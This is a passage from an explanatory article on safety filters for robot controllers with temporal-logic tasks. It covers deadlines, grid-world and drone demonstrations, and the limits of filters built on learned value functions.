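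This does not ensure that the robot completes the task. If the controller in room 0 always proposes to stay, the filter allows it every time, because the robot could still move later. With a deadline of 10 steps, the filter lets the robot stay nine times and then forces it to move. So and colleagues prove that a filtered robot satisfies the specification if every "until" in it has a deadline or if it has no "until", where "eventually" counts as an "until". The deadline must be counted from the start of the task, because a robot that always had 10 more steps could wait forever.

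A single deadline is not enough for a task such as "keep returning to the charger". An engineer could add a clock that counts the steps since the last visit and require that the count never exceed 50. This is an avoid problem, so the guarantee applies, but the clock multiplies the number of states by about 50. A simpler solution is to switch permanently to the optimal policy after a fixed time. That policy is optimal after any history, so it completes any task that the filter has kept achievable.

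### Demonstrations on a grid and with a drone

So and colleagues tested the filter on two agents in a grid world small enough to solve exactly. The agents must reach a worksite within 60 steps and eventually remain there, but they may not enter it without their gear. They must also keep returning to some wood and a saw, and they must fetch a key before passing any doors. They must always avoid walls and stay exactly two cells apart, so that they neither collide nor lose contact.

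In the test, agent 1 followed a policy for getting only coffee in one run and only tea in the other, while agent 2 followed the policy for the full specification. With the filter for the full specification, the team completed its task in both runs. With a filter that enforced only the wall and distance constraints, the two policies deadlocked, and the team stayed safe but did not complete the task.

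The second demonstration used a Crazyflie drone that flew between the centres of grid cells. Its specification was a shorter version of the same task, with 50 steps to reach the worksite. Its original controller tried only to reach the worksite, and without a filter the drone crashed. The filter for safety alone prevented the crash, but the drone got trapped. The drone completed the task only with the filter for the whole specification.

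Both specifications contain parts without a deadline, such as the key and the repeated visits to the wood and the saw, so the theorem about completion does not cover them. In the grid world, agent 2 was already working on the specification, which may explain why the team finished. The drone's controller had no such aim. So and colleagues show individual runs without success rates, and no finite run can confirm that a robot would keep returning to the wood and the saw forever.

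### Filters with learned values

These guarantees assume exact values and known, deterministic dynamics. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) notes that a Q function learned with a discount does not meet the definition of a safety filter. For example, the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues can give a positive value to a state from which a distant crash is certain. A filter that uses this value lets the robot enter such a state and intervenes only when no action can prevent the crash. For "q until r", the discount of Hsu and colleagues can give a negative value to a state from which the robot can satisfy the specification, so the filter overrides actions that would have been fine.

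Approximation adds errors of both kinds. The networks of Hsu and colleagues produced false successes, so a filter that relied on similar networks could approve actions after which the robot fails. Li, Gong and Herbert write that earlier learned reach-avoid methods give no firm guarantee for a whole set of states, although a filter can check individual states while the robot is running. With an accurate simulator, such a filter could test the backup policy from the next state before approving an action. This is straightforward for a task that ends, but for one that repeats forever, the simulation would have to continue until the robot returned to an earlier state with the same memory, which may never happen exactly in a continuous system.

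Random disturbances undermine the guarantee even when the values are exact. A gust of wind can push a drone from a state where the task is achievable to one where it is not, and the filter can react only afterwards. The controller of Li, Gong and Herbert allows for the worst possible disturbance, but only for a single target. So and colleagues leave extending their policies and filters to settings with opponents for future work.
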